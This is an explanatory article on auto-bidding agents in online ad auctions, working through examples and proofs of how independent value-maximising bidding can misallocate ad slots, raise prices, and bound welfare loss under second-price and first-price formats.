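# The tragedy of the commons among auto-bidding agents: why independent bidding can lower social welfare in ad auctions

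## Automated bidding, ad auctions and how welfare is measured

Websites, apps and search engines hold a separate auction for each chance to show an ad to one person. Most advertisers no longer pick their own bids. An advertiser states a goal and some limits, for instance as many sales as possible for $1,000, and software called an auto-bidding agent turns these into a bid in every auction. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, contrasts this practice with the older interface, where advertisers typed in a bid for each group of keywords. Individually, the agents save work and tend to get better results. But when many agents bid at once, each serving its own advertiser rather than maximizing the total value to all of them, ad space can go to advertisers who value it less. In the worst cases, half of the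 achievable value is lost. Economists use the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for situations in which sensible individual choices leave the group worse off.

Public figures on adoption are few, and the main ones come from companies that sell the service. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* reports that more than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, but the data are from March and April 2021 and don't show the share of spending. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), revenue from its Advantage+ campaigns, which automate a campaign end to end, passed an annual rate of $75 billion. That is a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue, which was $59.4 billion that quarter, or about $238 billion a year. The Advantage+ figure excludes campaigns that automate only the bidding, so the share of Meta's revenue that comes from automated bidding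 is probably higher.

### From page load to payment

Suppose a person opens a news article with an empty ad slot at the top. The publisher announces the slot to a supply-side platform, a firm that sells ad space for publishers, and an ad exchange opens an auction. The exchange then sends out a bid request, which *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) describes as a bundle of data on the user, the context and the auction. The request goes to demand-side platforms, firms that bid for advertisers, where an agent has to work out what the slot is worth.

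The agent predicts how much showing the ad is worth to the advertiser. Google's predictions use signals that include the user's device, location, browser, time of day and exact search words. Suppose the agent's model puts the chance of a click at 2% and the chance that a click leads to a sale at 5%, and the advertiser values a sale at $50. Showing the ad is then worth 0.02 × 0.05 × $50, or 5 cents. The agent multiplies this value by its bid multiplier, so with a multiplier of 1.2 it bids 6 cents. If the best rival bid is 4 cents, the agent wins, the ad appears, and the advertiser pays either 4 or 6 cents, depending on the pricing rule.

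On the largest platforms, one company now runs most of this chain. Google and Meta show ads in their own products, run the auctions and, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts, have replaced much of what demand-side platforms offered with their own auto-bidding. Auto-bidding gives them new control because they now set the bid in each auction. Under manual bidding, the advertiser set the bid, and in some products the platform was not allowed to change it, according to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025).

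Outside firms still run bidding agents. Third-party demand-side platforms sell bidding as a service, and an agency or large advertiser can use its own software on top of Google's to adjust bidding parameters across several accounts and search engines.

Who could coordinate the bidding agents depends on who runs them. A platform could in principle steer every agent it operates, and only the platform can change the auction rules. An outside bidding firm or an agency can align its own clients' bids, perhaps on several platforms at once, but cannot control other advertisers' bids. A single advertiser can change only its own goal and limits. Because the platform also collects the payments, advertisers have some reason to ask who would benefit from its coordination.

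### Three auction formats, one set of bids

Let three advertisers bid $10, $6 and $3 for a click.

In a **second-price auction** for one slot, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $10 and $6, the winner pays $6. Research on bidding algorithms commonly assumes this rule, as *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) does.

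In a **first-price auction**, the $10 bidder wins and pays $10. Google switched its ad exchange to this format in 2019, and Twitter followed for mobile apps in 2020.

A **generalised second-price auction** sells several slots at once, such as the positions on a page of search results, and each winner pays the next bid below its own. Suppose there are two slots and three bidders, who bid $10, $6 and $3 a click. The highest bidder gets the top slot at $6 a click, the second gets the lower slot at $3 a click, and the third gets nothing. Lower slots draw fewer clicks, which the models represent with a decay factor. A factor of 0.8 means the lower slot gets 80 clicks for every 100 in the top one.

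For an agent, the main difference between these formats is whether they are truthful. In a truthful auction, a bidder who wants to maximize value minus payment cannot do better than bidding its true value, whatever the others bid. The second-price auction is truthful because a winner's own bid does not affect its price. Bidding below value only risks losing a slot worth more than it costs, and bidding above value only risks winning one that costs more than it is worth. The first-price auction is not truthful. If the highest competing bid is $6, a bidder who values the click at $10 should bid just over $6.

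In the generalised second-price auction, unlike the second-price auction it resembles, a bidder can gain by bidding below its true value. Suppose the $10 bidder values a click at $10. The top slot gives it 100 clicks at a gain of $4 each, or $400. If it dropped its bid to $5, it would fall to the lower slot and get 80 clicks at a gain of $7 each, or $560. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction makes truthful bidding optimal even with several slots, by charging each winner for the value the other bidders lose because it takes part. Here the top bidder would pay $360 for its 100 clicks instead of $600, and would have no reason to move down.

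### The agent's problem

The standard formulation appears in Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023), *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*. The agent chooses its bids so as to

maximise Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ B (the budget constraint)

and Σⱼ pⱼ ≤ Σⱼ vⱼxⱼ (the return-on-spend, or RoS, constraint).

Here vⱼ is the value of slot j to the advertiser, xⱼ is 1 if the agent wins the slot and 0 if not, pⱼ is the payment, and B is the budget. An advertiser might ask for as many conversions (sales or sign-ups) as possible while spending at most $1,000 in total and at most $5 per conversion. If each conversion counts as $5 of value, the $5 limit becomes the RoS constraint above, which requires total value to be at least total payment. The same constraint covers an advertiser who wants $4 of sales for every dollar of advertising, if each $4 of sales counts as $1 of value. This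 rescaling lets one theory cover products with different names, chiefly target cost per acquisition and target return on ad spend.

In practice, platforms enforce the budget more strictly than the return target. An agent stops bidding when the budget runs out, but platforms tolerate small misses on the return target. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* describes a feature that lets advertisers set a tolerance around their target return so that the agent can bid on less obvious searches.

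An agent with the objective above is a value maximiser. It maximises total value within its constraints and gives no weight to money left over. Classical auction theory instead assumes a utility maximiser, which maximises the difference between value and payment. Suppose an advertiser values a morning slot and an evening slot at $10 each, and the highest rival bids in a second-price auction are $4 and $14 respectively. A utility maximiser buys only the morning slot, for a gain of $6. A value maximiser with an RoS constraint buys both, paying $18 for $20 of value. It can pay $14 for an evening slot worth $10 because the constraint applies to the totals, not to each slot.

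*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives several reasons for modelling advertisers as maximising value within set limits, rather than value minus payment. Firms often fix an advertising budget first and then seek the most reach it can buy. They can check afterwards whether an agent delivered the promised conversions within the limits, but can hardly check whether it maximised value minus payment, because that depends on what might have happened. They also often cannot put an exact dollar value on a click. These reasons explain why firms give agents such instructions, but do not show that firms are indifferent to money. The literature therefore also includes a hybrid agent, which subtracts some fraction of the payment from the value. Aggarwal and colleagues cite empirical work by Golrezaei and co-authors in which some ad buyers behave as if under a return constraint, even though the theory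 in that work treats them as utility maximisers.

### Why one multiplier is enough, and where it fails

An agent that bids in millions of truthful auctions needs only a single number rather than a separate plan for each auction.

Suppose the agent knew all the prices in advance. It would rank the slots by value per dollar and buy in that order until it reached a constraint. This is equivalent to buying every slot whose price is at most k times its value, for some multiplier k. In a second-price auction, the agent can follow this rule without knowing any prices by bidding k times its value for every slot. It then wins exactly the slots that satisfy the rule, at prices set by its rivals' bids. (The exact optimum may include only a fraction of the last slot, but this hardly matters when there are many slots.) Using the same multiplier in every auction is called uniform bidding.

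The algebra gives the value of k. Attach a penalty μ to each dollar of budget used and a penalty λ to each dollar by which payment eats into the RoS constraint. In each auction the agent then maximises

(1 + λ) × value won − (μ + λ) × payment.

Dividing by (μ + λ) leaves k × value won − payment, with k = (1 + λ)/(μ + λ). This is the objective of a utility maximiser whose value for the slot is k times the real one, and in a truthful auction such a bidder bids that value. So truthfulness, though defined for utility maximisers, also makes it optimal for a value maximiser to bid k times its real value. If only the RoS constraint binds, μ is zero and k equals 1 + 1/λ, which is above 1, so the agent bids more than the slot is worth to its advertiser. A utility maximiser with only a budget constraint bids its value divided by (1 + μ), which is never more than its value.

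The right penalties are not known in advance, so each agent estimates them from past data and adjusts them as it bids. For example, it can raise μ after an auction that cost more than the average budget per auction and lower μ after one that cost less. Platforms also have a cruder backup called throttling, which enters a campaign in only a random share of auctions. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* recommends throttling as a safeguard when a campaign is close to exhausting its budget or when spending data arrive late.

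Suppose the morning and evening slots are now sold by first-price auction. To win the evening slot, the agent needs a multiplier just above 1.4, so it bids a little over $14 on both slots and pays more than $28 for $20 of value, which breaks its constraint. With separate bids of just over $4 and just over $14, it could have won both for about $18. An agent restricted to one multiplier can win only the morning slot without breaking its constraint. Because the winner pays its own bid, the best bid depends on the competition in each auction as well as on value. Balseiro and colleagues describe a fix that uses k to rescale the value as before, then passes the result to a second routine that computes the best one-off bid for a bidder with that value. This works if the routine can estimate rival bids well, which may be difficult.

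Uniform bidding is still common, and researchers often assume it outside truthful auctions. For example, *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) gives each agent in a generalised second-price auction a single multiplier, between 0 and 1 for agents with a budget and between 1 and some cap for agents with a return target. Readers of any efficiency theorem should check whether it assumes uniform bidding.

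The formula for k does not split into one factor for λ and one for μ, so getting even one advertiser's bid right can take coordination between the program that manages the budget and the one that manages the return target. These are often separate services, sometimes run by different companies. Balseiro and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. If the return service sets a bid and passes it to the budget service to reduce, then on some inputs either the breach of the return target or the lost value grows in proportion to the number of auctions. If both services work in parallel and the agent uses the smaller of their two multipliers, the breach and the loss grow only with the square root of that number, the same rate as for a fully joint system.

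### Liquid welfare, revenue and surplus

To say that an allocation wastes value one needs a measure of value. Adding up what each slot is worth to its winner does not work well under budgets, because the sum counts value that the advertiser could never back with money. The usual replacement is liquid welfare, which Dobzinski and Paes Leme introduced in 2014. For each advertiser, take the value won, divide it by the required return, cap it at the budget, and then add up:

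liquid welfare = Σᵢ min(Bᵢ, value won by i ÷ required return of i).

It equals the most that a seller who knew everything about the advertisers could charge for the allocation.

Suppose a shoe shop with a budget of $100 values a front-page slot and a sports-page slot at $100 each. A bank with no effective budget limit values the front-page slot at $60 and the sports-page slot at $70. Both require a return of 1. Giving the shop both slots yields $200 of plain value but only $100 of liquid welfare, because the shop's budget caps its contribution. Giving the shop the front page and the bank the sports page yields $170 by either measure, which is the highest possible liquid welfare. The shop is therefore the rightful winner of the front-page slot, and the bank is the rightful winner of the sports-page slot.

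Platform revenue is the total that advertisers pay. If the shop pays $60 and the bank $50, revenue is $110, and the remaining $60 of the $170 in welfare is advertiser surplus, or value minus payment. Other prices would divide the same $170 differently without changing welfare. Revenue can never exceed liquid welfare, because no advertiser may pay more than its budget or its rescaled value. The two are equal when every advertiser has a binding constraint. Aggarwal and colleagues note that this is often the case for value maximisers, who keep spending until they reach a constraint. In such models, a gain in liquid welfare is also a gain in revenue.

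An agent whose return target binds has no surplus in rescaled terms, but its advertiser may still be making money. For example, a shop that earns $8 on each sale and tells its agent to pay up to $5 per sale keeps $3 when the target binds. Liquid welfare excludes that $3, as well as any negative effect of the ads on the people who see them.

### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

An equilibrium is a set of bids from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An agent that breaks a constraint counts as having failed completely, so every agent in an equilibrium satisfies its constraints. Whether a set of bids is an equilibrium also depends on which changes the definition allows. In the first-price example, the agent left with the morning slot cannot do better by changing its one multiplier, but it can by setting two separate bids. The same bids may be an equilibrium among uniform bidders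 but not among unrestricted ones.

Two agents may bid the same amount for a slot, and an equilibrium may exist only if the definition lets them share the slot in suitable fractions. Researchers have proved that, with such sharing allowed, equilibria exist in second-price auctions for agents with budgets and for agents with return targets. However, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria in arbitrary games.

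A market can have several equilibria, some worse than others. Its price of anarchy (PoA) is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. If the shop and the bank had an equilibrium in which the shop took both slots, the ratio there would be 170/100, or 1.7. The price of anarchy of an auction format is the highest such ratio over all possible markets. The share of welfare lost can be as high as 1 − 1/PoA, which is zero for a price of anarchy of 1, about 44% for 1.8 and half for 2. Some papers report the inverse, such as ½ instead of 2, but the figures here follow the convention in which larger is worse.

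Two theorems with the same price of anarchy may cover different sets of equilibria. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that their definition may not be standard, because it can exclude equilibria in which agents bid non-uniformly or make plainly inferior bids. The price of anarchy also doesn't predict how much welfare a given platform loses. An auction format with a price of anarchy of 2 may lose almost no welfare in most markets, since the theorem only rules out equilibria that lose more than half.

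## Tracing the loss to its source: three ways self-interested bidding goes wrong

A price of anarchy is a limit on how much value a market can lose, not an explanation of the loss. The cause is visible in the auction for a single slot. In a second-price auction with uniform bidding, each bidder bids its value times a multiplier, and the higher bid wins. If two bidders use the same multiplier, the one with the higher value wins, whether that multiplier is 1 or 50. If bidder 1's multiplier is three times bidder 2's, bidder 1 also wins slots that bidder 2 values up to three times as highly as bidder 1 does. The loss therefore comes from gaps between multipliers rather than from high bids in themselves.

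Self-interested bidding can go wrong in three ways. An agent with an RoS constraint can use the slack from cheap slots to outbid an agent that values another slot more. Agents can all raise their bids together and pay more for the same slots. An agent with a large budget can also push out one with a small budget that values the slots more. Slack and unequal budgets can lower welfare because they make agents' multipliers differ, while a general rise in bids mostly moves money to the platform. An advertiser who looks only at its own account mainly sees higher prices in all three cases.

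### Slack spent on overbidding

Take two slots and two value maximisers, each with an RoS constraint and no budget limit.

| | Value of slot A | Value of slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 1 |

With both multipliers at 1, bidder 1 wins A for nothing because bidder 2 bids 0 there. Bidder 2 wins B for 0.1. Welfare is 2, the highest possible. But bidder 1 paid nothing for a value of 1, so it has slack of 1.

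Now bidder 1 raises its multiplier to 11. It bids 11 for A and 1.1 for B, wins both, and pays 0 for A and 1 for B. Its total value of 1.1 exceeds its total payment of 1, so it still meets its constraint. To win B back, bidder 2 would have to bid more than 1.1 and would then pay 1.1 for a slot worth 1, which breaks its constraint. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own multiplier, so this is an equilibrium. Bidder 1 has gained 0.1 of value and bidder 2 has lost 1, so welfare has fallen from 2 to 1.1.

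The ratio of best to actual welfare is 2/1.1, or about 1.82. It gets closer to 2 as bidder 1's value for B shrinks. If that value is 0.01, bidder 1 needs a multiplier above 100, and welfare falls from 2 to 1.01, a ratio of 1.98. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) gives the original version of this example. It also proves that the ratio never exceeds 2 in markets of this kind, essentially because anyone who displaces a rightful winner must pay at least that winner's bid.

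Mehta (2022) points out in *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* that the second-price auction maximises welfare when bidders are utility maximisers, who would never pay 1 for a slot worth 0.1. This guarantee disappears once bidders maximise value under a return constraint.

Whether the bad outcome is inevitable depends on the definition of equilibrium. Suppose bidder 2 bids 2 for B while bidder 1 keeps its multiplier at 1. Bidder 2 still pays only 0.1, and bidder 1 can no longer afford B, since it would pay 2 for a total value of 1.1. Neither bidder can gain by changing its bids, so the efficient outcome is also an equilibrium under the plain definition, though it relies on bidder 1 leaving its slack unused. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition called maximal pacing, which allows an agent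 to have slack only if its multiplier has reached a fixed cap. With any cap above 10, bidder 1 then bids more than 1 for B, bidder 2 cannot afford to win it, and every equilibrium gives both slots to bidder 1. This stricter definition is probably closer to practice, since an agent that adjusts its multiplier from feedback will tend to raise it whenever it is beating its return target.

Bidder 1's advertiser would find nothing wrong in its reports, because it got 1.1 of value for 1 of spending, which is above target. The problem shows up only in the results for each slot, where B returned a tenth of what it cost. So a sensible first check is to list the slots for which each agent paid more than the slot was worth to it.

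That list alone does not prove a loss. In the earlier example of morning and evening slots, an agent paid $14 for an evening slot worth $10. If the losing bidder valued the slot at $14, the market lost $4 of value. If the loser valued it at $8 and also overbid, the slot still went to the bidder who valued it more, and only the price was inflated. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the losers' values. A platform that runs both agents has its own predictions of those values, while an outside bidding firm generally knows only its own clients' values.

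### Bidding up prices

*Bidding Machine* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learns to bid for one advertiser. An appendix contains one of the more explicit claims that ad auctions suffer from a tragedy of the commons. In its model, n advertisers with equal budgets B compete in T second-price auctions, and all place the same value v on a click. The click rate r, which is the chance that the user clicks an advertiser's ad, is drawn independently from the same distribution for each advertiser in each auction. Every advertiser uses the same bidding rule and spends its whole budget.

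The best rule is the one given earlier for a utility maximiser with only a budget constraint, which divides each value by (1 + μ). A slot is worth v·r here, so bids are proportional to the click rate. If click rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule becomes

b(r) = (B/T) · n(n + 1)/(n − 1) · r.

The factor in n is 6 with two or three bidders, about 12 with ten and about 102 with a hundred. It rises because each new advertiser adds a budget of B while the number of slots stays at T. All advertisers spend their full budgets, so the average price of a slot must be nB/T.

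By symmetry, each advertiser wins 1/n of the auctions. Ren and colleagues observe that each could have spent B/n instead of B and received the same clicks. They conclude that the equilibrium has "very low social welfare" and call it a tragedy of the commons that reflects a prisoner's dilemma.

The observation is right, but the conclusion about welfare does not follow. The appendix ranks outcomes by an advertiser's clicks and then, if the clicks are equal, by its cost. By that measure, every advertiser is worse off than it could be. But the measure ignores the seller, who receives the extra (n − 1)B, and welfare counts value, not payments. Total value in this model is as high as it can be. All bidders apply the same increasing function to their click rates, so the ad with the highest click rate wins every auction, and no other allocation would yield more clicks.

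With ten advertisers and 1,000 auctions, the best of ten click rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 10/11, so the auctions produce about 909 clicks, or 91 per advertiser. (Real click rates are far lower, but only the proportions matter here.) If all ten cut their bids to a tenth, the order of the bids does not change, and each still gets 91 clicks for a tenth of the money. In the appendix's limiting case, as the number of bidders grows without limit, everyone bids 0 and the auction picks a winner at random. With ten bidders, that would yield 500 clicks, or 50 each. Prices would be zero, but 45% of the clicks would be lost. A scheme that lowers bids therefore has to preserve their order, or it will create a misallocation that competition had avoided.

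The model leaves out ways in which high prices could eventually reduce value. It fixes the number of advertisers and their budgets, whereas real advertisers who make little on their ads may spend less or leave. It also has no return targets. When agents have such targets, raising each other's prices leaves them less room to buy other slots without missing the targets. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of bidders, such as the clients of one agency, in which only the member with the highest value bids against outsiders. The group won more total value and met its return targets better than when its members bid independently, both in theory, for a broad class of bidding algorithms, and in simulations. So members can lose value as well as money by bidding against each other. However, the result covers only the group, and some of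 its gain may come from slots that outsiders would otherwise have won.

A platform can recognise a pure price rise by checking which ads win. Multipliers and prices go up across the market, but each slot goes to the same ad as it would if every agent bid its value.

### Large budgets crowding out better matches

Suppose ten identical slots are for sale. A florist with a budget of $3 values each slot at $1, and a car maker with a budget of $20 values each at $0.60. Neither has an RoS constraint. If the car maker bids $0.60, the florist can outbid it for five slots before running out of money. The car maker gets the other five, and total value is $5 + $3 = $8. Now suppose the car maker's agent, which has plenty of money and no instruction to save it, raises its bid to $1.50. The florist's $3 now covers only two slots. The car maker gets eight, and total value falls to $2 + $4.80 = $6.80.

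Liquid welfare instead rises from $3 + $3 = $6 to $6.80, because it caps the florist's value at $3. Whether big budgets crowd out better matches may therefore depend on the welfare measure. The experiment that follows uses plain value.

In *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021) had two agents bid against each other in second-price auctions for one slot at a time. The agents had budgets but no return targets, and their values for each slot were drawn at random from the same distribution. The researchers varied the total budget and how it was divided between the agents. Both agents trained for 50,000 rounds with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible bid and increasingly picks the bid with the highest estimate. Each agent was rewarded for the value it won itself in the competitive version,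 and for the total value both agents won in the shared version.

At the largest total budget, the competitive agents reached a welfare of 57, 56 and 58 under the three budget splits, while the agents with shared rewards reached 64 each time. The two agents thus achieved 9% to 13% less welfare when they competed. Platform revenue changed much more, falling from 69, 85 and 71 under competition to 28, 26 and 30 with shared rewards.

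Wen and colleagues attribute the loss to an "oligarch", an agent that uses its larger budget to bid aggressively and take most of the slots. When one agent held 70% of the money, it won a total value of 36 to 41, depending on the total budget, while its rival won 16 to 21. With shared rewards, the richer agent won 33 to 38, which was less than before at three of the four budget levels and the same at the other.

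But unequal budgets cannot be the whole explanation. Competitive welfare was lowest, at 56, and revenue highest, at 85, in what appears to be the equal split (the middle figure in each set of three). This is probably because both agents had more money than they needed. Without a return target, an agent with spare budget gains from winning any slot of positive value at almost any price. If both agents bid high on nearly everything, their bids no longer follow their values closely, and the slot often goes to the agent that values it less. Imperfect learning may also cause part of the loss, because the rules that Q-learning settles on may not be an equilibrium.

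The same paper's tests on Alibaba's auction logs fit the crowding-out explanation better. Shared rewards raised welfare by 3.4 points when budgets were unequal, but by only 0.2 points (from 104.1 to 104.3) when they were equal, a gain well within the variation between runs. Each agent bid for a whole group of advertisers, so the results are only loosely comparable with those for two single bidders. Still, anyone who suspects crowding out should check both whether budgets are unequal and whether agents have money left over with no return target to restrain them.

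The fall in revenue has a separate cause. The agents with shared rewards had also learned to keep their bids low, which Wen and colleagues call collusion. In the equal split, shared rewards raised total value by 8 and cut the platform's revenue by 59, so most of the advertisers' gain came from paying less. The paper goes on to propose a training scheme meant to keep the better allocation without losing as much revenue.

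### Separating lost value from moved money

The table shows how differently total value and total payment can change. Each row goes from the better outcome for advertisers to the worse one. The third row comes from *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (Mou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which constructs a market with three agents, ten slots and two equilibria.

| Case | Total value | Total payment |
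|---|---|---|
| Two slots: bidder 1's multiplier goes from 1 to 11 | 2 → 1.1 | 0.1 → 1 |
| Ten identical advertisers: from a tenth of their equilibrium bids to full bids | 909 → 909 clicks | B → 10B |
| Mou and colleagues: from the better equilibrium to the worse | 38.368 → 36.462 | 17.546 → 17.546 |
| Wen and colleagues, equal budgets: from shared to competitive rewards | 64 → 56 | 26 → 85 |

In the two-slot example, the advertisers' surplus falls from 1.9 to 0.1. Half of that 1.8 drop becomes platform revenue, and the other half is welfare lost to misallocation. In the example with ten identical advertisers, the whole loss is a transfer to the platform.

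The example by Mou and colleagues is the reverse, a misallocation without any transfer. All three agents spend their entire budgets in both equilibria, so the platform earns the same revenue, yet one equilibrium yields 5.2% more value than the other. The multipliers are consistent with the idea that gaps between them cause the loss. The two agents that hold 96% of the total budget have multipliers of 0.664 and 1.290 in the worse equilibrium, a ratio of nearly 2, and 1.015 and 0.856 in the better one, a ratio of about 1.2.

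Revenue is therefore a poor measure of lost value. It rose tenfold in the two-slot case while welfare fell by almost half, and it did not change in the third row. The earlier point that revenue equals liquid welfare assumes that every advertiser has a binding constraint. In the two-slot case bidder 1 starts with slack, so revenue can rise while welfare falls. In the third row the constraints do bind, but liquid welfare doesn't show the loss either. It is 17.546 in both equilibria if each agent wins at least as much value as it spends. On a platform where budgets are the main constraint, plain value is worth measuring as well.

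When agents have only return targets, a platform can measure the misallocation by subtracting the winner's value from the highest bidder value for each slot and adding up the differences. Any other loss to the advertisers is a transfer. Budgets make the calculation harder, at least for liquid welfare, because the best winner for one slot depends on what each advertiser has already won. The platform has to compute the best overall allocation and compare it with the actual one.

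### How well the commons and the prisoner's dilemma fit

The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose essay popularized the tragedy of the commons, described a pasture open to all. Each herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The prisoner's dilemma has a similar structure. Each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

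In ad auctions, low prices, or more exactly the gap between what slots are worth and what they cost, are a better candidate for the commons than the slots themselves. The number of slots does not depend on the bidding, and each slot goes to a single winner. In a second-price auction, an agent that raises its bid pays no more for the slots it was already winning. The higher bid raises prices only for other bidders. Each agent thus keeps the benefit of bidding higher and passes the cost to others, as Hardin's herders do.

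The price rise described by Ren and colleagues matches this pattern well if we consider only the advertisers. They would all benefit if they all restrained their bids, but each has a reason to break that restraint. Unlike overgrazing, which destroys the pasture, the price rise transfers money from the advertisers to the platform. A regulator who cares about total value would therefore have little reason to intervene, and might see an agreement to restrain bids as a cartel.

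Overbidding from slack matches Hardin's story in that the private gain is much smaller than the harm to others: bidder 1 gains 0.1 of value while bidder 2 loses 1. In Hardin's story, however, everyone ends up worse off, whereas here bidder 1 does better by its own objective. Its monetary surplus still drops from 1 to 0.1, so if the advertiser cares about that surplus and chose a return target only for convenience, bidder 1 is worse off too.

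The prisoner's dilemma also has only one equilibrium, while markets with slack can have several. Suppose that bidder 2 in the two-slot example instead values A at 0.1, so that the bidders are mirror images of each other, and that agents keep raising their multipliers while they have slack. In one equilibrium, both multipliers are 10. Each bidder wins its own slot and pays 1 for it, so welfare is 2, all of which goes to the platform. In another, bidder 1 has a multiplier of 11 and bidder 2 has a multiplier of 1. Bidder 1 wins both slots for a total of 1.1, the most its constraint allows, and welfare is 1.1. A third equilibrium has the roles reversed. Which equilibrium a market reaches may depend on its history. In their survey, Aggarwal and colleagues describe a two-bidder market with two stable equilibria, where the starting multipliers determine which one the agents reach. In such a market,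 it may be enough to steer agents to a better equilibrium, without stopping them all from doing what is best for themselves.

With unequal budgets the analogy is weaker, because the agent with more money mostly did better under competition and would have little reason to agree to a truce. The equal split in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, who cite Hardin, is the closest match. The two agents together paid 85 instead of 26 and won 56 of value instead of 64, so if they shared these totals about evenly, each paid more and won less. Their competition raised prices and weakened the connection between bids and values, which an auction needs to put ads in the right place. The platform collected the higher payments, but nobody received the lost 8 of value.

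## Calculating the worst-case loss for each auction format

The examples so far measured a loss by working out every bid, which nobody can do in advance for a real market with millions of slots. In *Autobidding with Constraints*, Aggarwal and colleagues proved a bound of 2 for second-price auctions. We can apply this bound without knowing the bids because it follows from the pricing rule and the RoS constraints.

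### The second-price proof, line by line

This calculation covers any number of single-slot second-price auctions and any number of value maximisers. Each agent has an RoS constraint and no budget limit. No agent uses a multiplier below 1, so every bid is at least the bidder's value. The steps follow the short version in Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers*. OPT is the best possible welfare, W is the welfare the agents reach, and R is their total payments. Without budgets, OPT is the sum of the rightful winners' values across all slots.

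1. If the rightful winner wins a slot, that slot adds the same amount to W as to OPT.
2. If the rightful winner loses, the price is the highest losing bid. That is at least the rightful winner's bid, which is at least its value. So the slot adds at least as much to R as to OPT.
3. Every slot falls under line 1 or line 2, so OPT ≤ W + R.
4. Each agent pays no more in total than the value it wins, so R ≤ W.
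5. Therefore OPT ≤ W + R ≤ 2W.

In the two-slot example, where OPT is 2, W is 1.1 and R is 1, line 3 holds with only 0.1 to spare. Markets of this kind can have ratios arbitrarily close to 2, so no better general bound is possible for this auction.

The proof requires only that agents meet their return targets and do not bid below value. It therefore applies even when agents are still adjusting their bids and have not reached equilibrium, as long as both conditions hold. It also does not require uniform bidding.

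The same steps give a tighter cap on the loss for a particular market. When a rightful winner loses a slot, the loss is its value for the slot minus the actual winner's. By line 2, that is at most the price minus the actual winner's value. So the total loss cannot exceed the total amount by which winners paid more than their slots were worth to them. In the two-slot example, bidder 1 paid 1 for a slot worth 0.1, so the cap is 0.9, which equals the actual loss.

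The total overpayment on the overpaid slots listed in the previous section is therefore an upper bound on the loss, and computing it requires only prices and winners' values. An outside bidding firm can do the same calculation for the slots its own clients won.

### Where each assumption enters

Line 2 assumes that no agent bids below its value, and it fails if a rightful winner does. Suppose bidder 1 values a slot at 1 and bids 101, while bidder 2 values it at 100 and bids 0. Bidder 1 wins and pays nothing, and bidder 2 would have to pay 101 to win the slot. This is an equilibrium with a ratio of 100, and larger numbers can make the ratio arbitrarily large. The usual defence is that bidder 2's bid is plainly inferior, since an agent with only an RoS constraint never loses by raising a second-price bid to its value.

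An agent short of budget has good reason to bid below value, but the bound still holds for liquid welfare if each slot is small relative to budgets. An agent that bids low because it has run out of money has spent its whole budget, and under an RoS constraint it has won at least that much value. It therefore already adds its full budget to liquid welfare, which is the most it could add under any allocation. Lines 1 to 3 then need to cover only the slots that the best allocation gives to the other agents, and the total is still at most W + R.

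Line 4 requires every agent to have a return target, so it fails for an agent that has only a budget. In the earlier example of the florist and the car maker, if the car maker instead values each of the ten slots at 1 cent, has plenty of money and bids $5, it wins all ten at $1 each, paying $10 for 10 cents of value. The florist, who still values each slot at $1 and has $3, cannot afford even one slot at $5. The best total value is $10, so the ratio is 100. The theorem by Aggarwal and colleagues formally covers such agents, because it allows any number of constraints that cap spending at a fixed sum plus an amount for each slot won. But for an agent with only a budget, the theorem's definition of liquid welfare counts the whole budget whatever the agent wins, so the guarantee means little.

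The proof assumes that the agents' predictions are correct, because it adds up their predicted values. If an agent's model overstates conversions for some kinds of slot, the agent can appear to meet its target while its advertiser pays more than the value it gets. Line 4 then fails for the real values, and the true ratio can exceed 2.

Line 2 relies on the second-price rule, under which the winner pays the displaced bidder's bid. Other auction formats need a different argument.

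### First-price auctions

Bidding below value is normal in a first-price auction, because the winner pays its own bid. The bound is still 2 for value maximisers with RoS constraints. *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth, 2022) proved this for fixed bids, and *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to agents that randomise their bids.

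The proof uses the value an agent would get if it switched to bidding exactly its value for every slot. It would pay exactly what each slot it won was worth, so it would meet its RoS constraint. It would also win every slot for which it is the rightful winner and no rival bids above its value. In equilibrium the agent cannot gain by switching, so it must already be winning at least that much value, perhaps from other slots. For each remaining slot, some rival bids more than the rightful winner's value, and the price is at least that bid. Adding up over all agents and slots gives OPT ≤ W + R, where OPT is the optimal welfare, W is the equilibrium welfare and R is the revenue. The RoS constraints imply R ≤ W, so OPT ≤ 2W.

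If bids are random, either case can occur for each slot. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no rival bids above the rightful winner's value of 10. The slot then contributes 7 to the value the agent could secure by switching and at least 3 to expected payments, so the total is still at least 10.

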